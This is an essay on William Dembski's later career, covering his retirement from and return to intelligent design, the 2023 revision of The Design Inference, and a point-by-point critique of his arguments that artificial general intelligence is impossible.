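That March, the Calvinist blog Triablogue (2010) guessed that Dembski had caved under pressure, and that Patterson, whose natural supporters were young-earth creationists, had Allen attack Nettles to deflect attention from his own administration. Dembski has since confirmed the first guess, but the second remains unconfirmed.

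In NCSE's *Dembski and the Scandal of the Evangelical Mind*, Josh Rosenau argues that the only real censorship Dembski seems to have faced came from evangelical institutions. Dembski had appeared in *Expelled* (2008), a documentary accusing mainstream academia of persecuting design theorists. Rosenau is largely right. Baylor, where administrators pressed Dembski to sign a false explanation in 2000, is also a Baptist university. Dembski refused to sign, and the Discovery Institute paid for the lawyer who helped him keep his contract. At Southwestern he gave in, and for six years he let stand a statement that did not express his beliefs.

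### Leaving in stages

Dembski says this incident was probably the main reason he left seminary teaching. He decided to go into business, where his income would not depend on "theological correctness". He stayed at Southwestern for about two more years and says the school decimated its philosophy department in that time. In 2012 he moved to Iowa, where his wife's family could help with their son. The Discovery Institute took him back as a full-time fellow for two years, and he finished *Being as Communion* (2014), which he regards as the best summary of his work on design.

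From 2015 he worked mainly in education. In a blog post that November, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski* (2015), he wrote that he was happy with his years in intelligent design but "it's time to move on". He added that he still planned second editions of *The Design Inference* and *No Free Lunch*.

The next year Dembski explained himself in an interview with Sean McDowell, who teaches Christian apologetics at Biola University and had written a book with him. McDowell (2016) published it as *How is the Intelligent Design Movement Doing?* on September 8. Dembski called himself "largely retired" from intelligent design and said he wasn't sure he had much to add to his 2014 book. But he was about to publish another book on it, and he insisted that his side had "by far the better argument". He believed that the work on conservation of information had shown naturalistic evolution to be a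 failure.

He criticized the churches much more harshly, saying that on balance they had been "somewhere between useless and downright counterproductive". He said young-earth creationists had been friendly in the early 2000s, until they realized that intelligent design would not support their reading of Genesis. He called the Noah's Ark theme park in Kentucky an embarrassment and estimated that its $100 million cost was several times what anyone had spent on intelligent design in twenty years. In a note added after the interview, he apologized to young-earth creationists who hold their view undogmatically. He objected to those who used it "as a club", as some had against him "with my job on the line".

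On September 23, fifteen days after the interview, Dembski announced his official retirement. In a statement quoted in Wikipedia's *William A. Dembski*, he gave up every official connection with the movement, including the Discovery Institute fellowship he had held since 1996. In another passage, quoted in Triablogue's *Dembski drops out of the ID movement* (2016), he gave a personal reason, saying that the camaraderie he used to feel with his colleagues at the institute had "largely dwindled". Triablogue attributed the decision to burnout and noted that he had not recanted his position.

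The announcement ended his formal ties, but he had been withdrawing for more than a year. Nothing in the interview suggests that he had come to doubt his argument, though he had lost confidence that it would prevail soon. In 2002 he had told a conference of skeptics that intelligent design was "threatening to be mainstream", but he now told McDowell that he wasn't holding his breath. In the updated Barham interview, he says that in his forties he expected to live to see it win, but that close to sixty he was no longer sure. He also says he was tired of isolation and controversy.

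His new business was educational software and websites. He worked with a startup that turned lessons into games, and he wanted to provide free schooling in poorer countries. He co-wrote a biography of Jaime Escalante, a high school teacher famous for his success teaching mathematics. In 2018 he helped design GhostDetect, a program for detecting ghostwriting. The program was close to his old subject, since plagiarism was one of the examples in *The Design Inference*.

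### Whether he repudiated his work

Some critics took the retirement as an admission of error. In a 2020 video discussion, the computational biologist Joshua Swamidass said that Dembski had "backed off" from *The Design Inference* and no longer thought the explanatory filter was the right way to make the case. In *Retirement ≠ Repudiation*, Dembski answered that he repudiated none of his work and that his position on the filter had not changed since 2004.

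Swamidass had some evidence, because in 2008 Dembski had written on his blog, Uncommon Descent, that he had "pretty much dispensed with" the filter. He said it wrongly suggests that chance, necessity and design exclude one another, and that specified complexity alone is a clearer test. When supporters reminded him of this in 2020, he called the statement "an unnecessary concession to critics" and said the filter was fine after all.

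To show that the filter can handle mixed causes, he described a rusty car. Necessity explains why the car loses about ten pounds a year to rust, chance explains the pattern of rust on the doors, and design explains the structure of the chassis. One only has to be exact about what one is explaining. The example works because each cause accounts for a different feature. Biologists, however, explain a single feature, such as an eye, by random variation and natural selection working together. The filter can handle that only if someone calculates the probability of the eye under the combined process, and nobody has done that calculation.

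Swamidass was wrong about the larger point. In 2008 Dembski gave up only the procedure and kept specified complexity, on which the filter depends, as he had written in 2004. But Dembski's claim that his position hasn't changed is also too strong, because he has revised his theory more than once, though without giving up its conclusion. Nobody was threatening his job over the filter in 2008, so he probably meant what he wrote then. He also concedes that one of the book's formal requirements was unnecessary, that the investigator's background knowledge must not affect the probability of the event. And he now says that conservation of information serves the same purpose as specified complexity "with still greater theoretical power".

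### The return and the second edition

Dembski stayed in touch with the movement in retirement. In 2017 he published *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* with Marks and Ewert, and in 2019 he spoke at an anniversary meeting for the 1993 conference that he regards as the movement's formal beginning. In February 2021 the Discovery Institute's news site announced "his return to the intelligent design arena". The institute also made him a fellow again. His CV lists his current employment as "tech entrepreneur" and founding senior fellow of the Center for Science and Culture, and Reasons to Believe's *William A. Dembski* also describes him as a founding senior fellow. The Barham interview was updated in September 2023 but still says that he resigned his fellowship and that his work is "focused elsewhere". That passage seems to be left over from an earlier version.

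The main product of his return was the second edition of *The Design Inference*, written with Ewert and published in 2023. Cambridge University Press had published the first edition, but the second came from the Discovery Institute's own press, so it lacks the outside endorsement that made the original valuable to the movement. Dembski told the podcast *ID the Future* that he stood by the 1998 book but had learned a lot since then, particularly from Marks and Ewert. He also discussed what his methods imply for evolutionary theory, on which the first edition had taken no position.

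The most important technical change concerns which patterns count as specifications. Dembski and Ewert drop the requirement about background knowledge and look instead at how short a description of the event can be. Specified complexity becomes a difference between two quantities, both measured in bits:

specified complexity = −log₂ P(E | H) − K(E)

The first term measures how improbable the event E is under the chance hypothesis H, and K(E) is the length of the shortest description of E in a fixed language. A thousand heads in a row has 1,000 bits of improbability, and a suitable language can describe it in fewer than 100 bits, so its specified complexity is over 900 bits. A typical jumbled sequence of a thousand tosses is just as improbable, but the shortest way to describe it is to list it, so its specified complexity is about zero.

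Dembski, Ewert and Marks had developed this measure in papers from 2013 onward, under the name algorithmic specified complexity. If H is true, the probability of getting n bits or more is at most 2^-n. This is because each outcome scoring at least n bits has a probability of at most 2^-n × 2^-K, where K is the length of its description, and the 2^-K terms for all outcomes add up to at most 1 if no description in the language is the beginning of another.

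This improves on the 1998 definition, which left more to the investigator's judgment. She still has to choose the language before she sees the result, because otherwise she could invent a one-word name for whatever happened and call it a short description.

The new measure doesn't solve the problem of choosing H, as the palindromes of Elsberry and Shallit show. Suppose their procedure produces a palindrome of 1,000 bits. If H treats all strings of that length as equally likely, the palindrome has 1,000 bits of improbability. Describing it takes only about 500 bits, since the first half determines the second, which leaves about 500 bits of specified complexity. If H is instead the random procedure that produced the string, the string has only 500 bits of improbability, and its specified complexity is about zero. High specified complexity is therefore good evidence against the chance hypothesis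 used in the formula, but not against other unguided processes.

On April 1, 2026, Dembski became the first person to hold his present post at Cornerstone University. It was his first academic appointment since he left Southern Evangelical Seminary in 2013. Cornerstone is a Christian university, and he had said that most such institutions would never hire him. By then he was writing regularly about artificial intelligence.

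## Writing on artificial intelligence, from the 1998 Kurzweil debate to 2026

Dembski was interested in artificial intelligence before he worked on intelligent design. In 1981, as a graduate student in psychology, he sat in on a course that required students to write a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the patient typed. The teacher suggested "I understand" as a stock reply for when the program had no other response, and the students saw the irony. A few years later Dembski won a National Science Foundation fellowship and began building an expert system for statistics, a program that would apply a specialist's rules. The project stalled because he could not connect LISP, the AI language of the time, to the statistics package's Fortran code.

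### The Telecosm discussion and the Larson review

In 1998 Dembski moderated a discussion at Telecosm, a technology conference hosted by the writer George Gilder. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was previewing his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, argued that computing power would keep growing until machines could simulate the human brain, and that people would then have to upload themselves to keep up.

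His three respondents, the philosopher John Searle and the biologists Michael Denton and Thomas Ray, were all critical to some degree. Searle repeated his Chinese Room argument that running a program is not the same as understanding, because someone who knows no Chinese could give the right answers by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Denton said that nobody understood even a single neuron well enough to simulate it. He also pointed out that some microorganisms can regrow from random fragments, as if a piece of a jumbo jet's wing turned into a complete toy-sized jet.

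Dembski thought Denton's response was the most interesting and still finds it persuasive. It is a good objection to Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain but is much weaker against large language models (LLMs), because their developers never tried to simulate real neurons.

In 2021 Dembski reviewed *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a programmer with training in philosophy. His review, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in Mind Matters News, which belongs to a Discovery Institute center where Dembski is a fellow. In it he calls Larson's case "devastating". Larson argued that nobody knew how to program abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to the hypothesis that best explains it, and that computers lacked the knowledge of the world that language depends on. His evidence included Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too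 big", where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Dembski wrote that machines did no better than chance on the sentences known as Winograd schemas. That was already out of date, since researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had reported about 90% accuracy on the standard set in 2019. He has since changed his mind, and says in *Anti-AI Absolutism* (Mind Matters News, 2026) that machines have passed both Winograd schemas and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

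### The AGI idol

In a long essay on his website, Dembski says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, whereas Larson thought it might still be possible. Dembski discussed the essay in February 2024 on the Mind Matters News podcast *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence*. He must have revised it afterwards, because the current text cites a newspaper article from late March.

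In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, Dembski defines AGI as a computing machine that "matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability". He claims that nobody will ever build it and that believing in it degrades people, whether or not it is possible.

Dembski takes the second claim from the Bible, where Isaiah 44 describes a craftsman who burns part of a tree to cook his food, carves the rest into an idol and worships it. The idol has power over him only because of what he believes about it. In the same way, Dembski thinks, people who expect machines to surpass them come to regard themselves as inferior machines and then hand over their time and judgment to technology.

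This claim depends on the first more than he admits. He calls AGI a fraud because it substitutes something lesser for something greater, but a machine that exceeded people in every way would not obviously be lesser. He raises this possibility but sets it aside for lack of evidence. Believing in AGI also doesn't commit anyone to thinking that people are machines, since two very different things can be good at the same work. Many of the harms he describes, such as compulsive phone use, come from companies competing for attention and would exist even if nobody had heard of AGI.

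Dembski also argues that computers cannot be conscious. He imagines an unlimited number of doors, where a closed door stands for 0 and an open one for 1. If people opened and closed the doors in the right order, they could run any algorithm. If a human being is an algorithm, then some pattern of slamming doors would be somebody sharing a glass of wine with his beloved. Dembski calls this idea "bonkers", and many people share that intuition. But his definition of AGI mentions only cognitive ability, and here he adds consciousness to it, so a machine could outperform everyone at everything and still not count as AGI.

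### The oracle argument

His main argument against AGI uses an idea from computer science. An oracle is an outside source that supplies an algorithm with answers. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 dissertation to study the limits of computation. Dembski says that people are the oracles of AI, and he argues as follows:

1. The outputs of an LLM stay within a fixed space with finitely many dimensions, so they contain nothing fundamentally new.
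2. Models that learn from their own output collapse.
3. People can receive information from outside the physical world.
4. Machines will therefore always need people, and AGI is impossible.

Dembski says that LLMs "need continual propping up from our human intelligence" even after people have designed them, written their training text and trained them.

For the first premise, Dembski says that the spaces in question are simplexes, shapes like triangles in which every point is a weighted average of the corners. He thinks this makes a model's output converge to the center, "a point of mediocrity". An LLM does have a simplex, because at each step it gives every possible next word a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. But nothing forces the output toward the center, and when one word has a probability of 1, the output is at a corner.

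The output is not an average of the training data either, because neural networks are nonlinear. One common kind of unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For the inputs −1 and 1, it outputs 0 and 1, which average 1/2. But for the average of those inputs, 0, it outputs 0. So even a single unit's output for an average of inputs can differ from the average of its outputs, and an LLM stacks many layers of nonlinear units.

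Having finitely many dimensions does not prevent novelty. There are about 10^1431 possible texts of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space, and every new paragraph of that length that anyone writes in those characters is one of them. Dembski's own work on search makes the same assumption, because it treats a successful search as finding a small target in a space that already contained it.

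For the second premise, he quotes the abstract of *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They found that training on model-generated text causes "irreversible defects", because the rarer kinds of content disappear, and they called this model collapse. The effect is real, but it depends on what happens to the original data.

Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements and then generates 100 artificial ones around its estimate. If each later model uses only the previous model's artificial measurements, it adds its own sampling error, and after k generations the expected squared error is k times what it was at first. If each model instead uses all the earlier data, including the real measurements, the newest batch is only 1/k of the total in generation k, so it adds only 1/k² as much squared error as the first batch did. The sum 1 + 1/4 +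 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65, so the error stays bounded. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and found the same contrast in experiments with language models.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but to improve without people, a model also needs some way to tell its good output from its bad output. Dembski himself discusses an example, AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. It could improve this way because the rules determine who won. Dembski answers that this works only where a computer can represent the task neatly and measure success. That restriction is fair, but formal mathematics and much programming meet it. People had to write the rules, but they did so once, in advance, and Dembski has said that this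 kind of help isn't what he means by an oracle.

His evidence for the third premise is mostly testimony. Einstein said ideas come from God. Henri Poincaré said the solution to a mathematical problem came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, when he had not been thinking about mathematics. Dembski compares people to radios, which play music that comes from elsewhere, and says quantum indeterminacy "cannot rule out" an outside source.

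Poincaré himself took these sudden ideas as a sign of long unconscious work. If information can enter the physical world through quantum events, it is hard to see why it should enter only brains. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, and an engineer could take the random numbers from a quantum device. Dembski must explain why organisms can receive this information and machines can't, but his answer, that organisms aren't mechanisms, assumes the point in dispute.

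Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people are not the only source of new information. A machine with a camera or a laboratory instrument can learn things that nobody has told it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence against the first premise comes from mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic described an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of its model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The result relied on decades of earlier research but had not been proved before.

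On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Any standard for "fundamentally new" that excluded this proof would also exclude nearly all human mathematics.

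Dembski's best remaining defense is that a person was involved, since Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together and Alpöge could be called the oracle. But one case of a person helping can't show that machines will always need people, as the argument was supposed to. In August, by Anthropic's account, people set Claude the problem and checked its result afterwards. Dembski's case is reduced to the observation that people still choose the big problems and often steer the work, and that could change with the next model.

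Others have tried similar defenses. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) mentions a fellow researcher who told him that AI isn't creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström rightly calls this moving the goalposts, although a machine that never chose its own questions would lack some of the independence Dembski requires of AGI. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. They may be right about what mathematicians want, but a proof that people can't follow is hardly evidence that people supplied the ideas.

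### Children, chess programs and cars

Dembski's three other arguments compare people with machines. He calculates that a child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would have heard about a billion by the age of ten. That is far more than any child hears, yet LLMs train on at least hundreds of billions of words. The gap suggests that people and machines learn differently, but it doesn't show how good a machine can get if it has the data.

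He also says that AI is confined to single domains. A chess program can't play Minecraft, and combining two programs doesn't produce a general learner. For AGI, he writes, machines would have to learn "novel skills and tasks for which they were not explicitly" programmed. The ARC-AGI-3 test now measures something close to this by putting a model in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Although Dembski can still say that the messy physical world is harder than these computer environments, he can no longer say that researchers "have no idea" how to get beyond single domains.

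In his third argument, Dembski worries that engineers will make roads easier for self-driving cars instead of making the cars better. He cites a road in Los Angeles that kept confusing Tesla's software until the company had lane markers painted on it. His colleague Robert Marks calls roads rebuilt for machines a "virtual railroad". Dembski doubts that self-driving cars could cope with the back roads of West Virginia, or with Moldova, where drivers settle the right of way by eye contact.

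Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary city streets, with fewer injury crashes than human drivers. So Dembski was wrong that driverless cars need specially rebuilt roads, but right that they get into trouble in unusual situations.

### What he fears

Dembski does not expect a machine takeover. In *Bill Dembski*, a May 2025 Mind Matters News podcast whose AI portion seems to date from early 2024, he says that any overlords would be people "pulling strings", like the Wizard of Oz behind his curtain. He worries that people will give up their autonomy to systems that nobody can overrule. In the essay, he compares such systems to the decree in the Book of Daniel that sent Daniel to the lions, which even the king who issued it could not take back. His modern example is the DAO, an investment fund run by computer code on the Ethereum network, from which a hacker took about $50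 million by exploiting a flaw.

This argument doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. If anything, more capable machines make it stronger, because people will be more tempted to defer to them.

He also predicts that people will use AI to fake AGI. His example is a video with over 100 million views in which a robot seems to play table tennis against a top player. The robot is computer-generated, and Dembski says real robots can't play a decent game. A few months later, in August 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its robot had won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

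Worrying about fakes is reasonable, but the prediction also lets him dismiss any success as a trick. This is harder with a Lean proof, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can check it. But checking the proof doesn't show who came up with the ideas, so a skeptic can still wonder how much a human contributed.

Dembski recommends putting human connections ahead of machines and improving education so that machines remain servants. He points out that the number of chess grandmasters has grown from about 80 in 1972 to nearly 2,000, although a phone program can beat them all. Players train with computers and then compete against each other. He scorns a universal basic income for people whose jobs AI replaces, because he thinks that people need meaningful work and that there will always be some. He bases the second claim on farm workers who found other jobs after technology displaced them.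 But the past would be a poor guide if machines could do the new jobs too, so his argument relies on his claim that AGI is impossible.

### Schools and a short story

Dembski has never opposed AI as such. In October 2025 he published *A Non-Transhumanist Vision for AI in Education* on his Substack, and Mind Matters News reprinted it in November. Dembski (2025) wants students to train with AI, as chess players do, and then prove themselves without it. He says that once the software is set up, it mainly needs a monitor, who can know much less than a teacher. The proposal is surprising because he ended his 2024 essay by praising a Silicon Valley school that keeps screens out of its classrooms.

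Doug Smith, a software developer who admires Dembski's work on design, objected in *Why I Respectfully Disagree With Bill Dembski on AI in Education* (Mind Matters News, 2025). He wrote that chatbots are built to foster attachment and that learners can't rely on them. He quoted the writer Gary Smith's dilemma that if you know the answer, you don't need an LLM, and if you don't know it, you can't trust one.

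Dembski acknowledges that LLMs make mistakes. He once asked ChatGPT for 25 cases of academic misconduct, and in seven of them the accused was innocent or there wasn't enough evidence to charge anyone. In the essay, and again in a July 2025 podcast, Intelligent Design the Future's *Bill Dembski* (2025), he advises verifying LLM answers before trusting them. In his January 2026 reply to Smith, he calls the dilemma too simple, because people often recognize a correct answer that they couldn't have recalled, and can look up the rest. He compares LLMs to dictionaries, which are useful even though they don't understand the words they contain. He agrees with Smith that intimate relationships with chatbots are "perverse". He also grants that Smith's example of Chinese schools, where students wore headbands that tracked their attention, counts against his own suggestion of monitoring brain activity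 in class.

In March 2026 Dembski published *Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence*, a short story set in a world where AGI has arrived. A battery magnate named Elliot Pryce uploads his mind to a computer and destroys every rival superintelligence by cutting off its power. He outlives the human race, gets bored with every pleasure he can simulate, and finally shuts himself down. Because it is fiction, the story doesn't commit Dembski to thinking that any of this could happen. It sets aside his claim that AGI is impossible, but it again makes a man the tyrant and keeps his warning about what wanting AGI does to people.

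The story also repeats the 2024 essay's argument that digital immortality would be tedious. A computer has finitely many states, so an uploaded mind that ran forever would have to repeat itself. But Dembski allows at most 10^240 computational steps in the history of the universe, and a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, so the mind would not have to repeat a state before those steps ran out. His stronger argument is that uploading could at best extend life, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

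Dembski does not appear to have responded publicly to the mathematical results of 2026.
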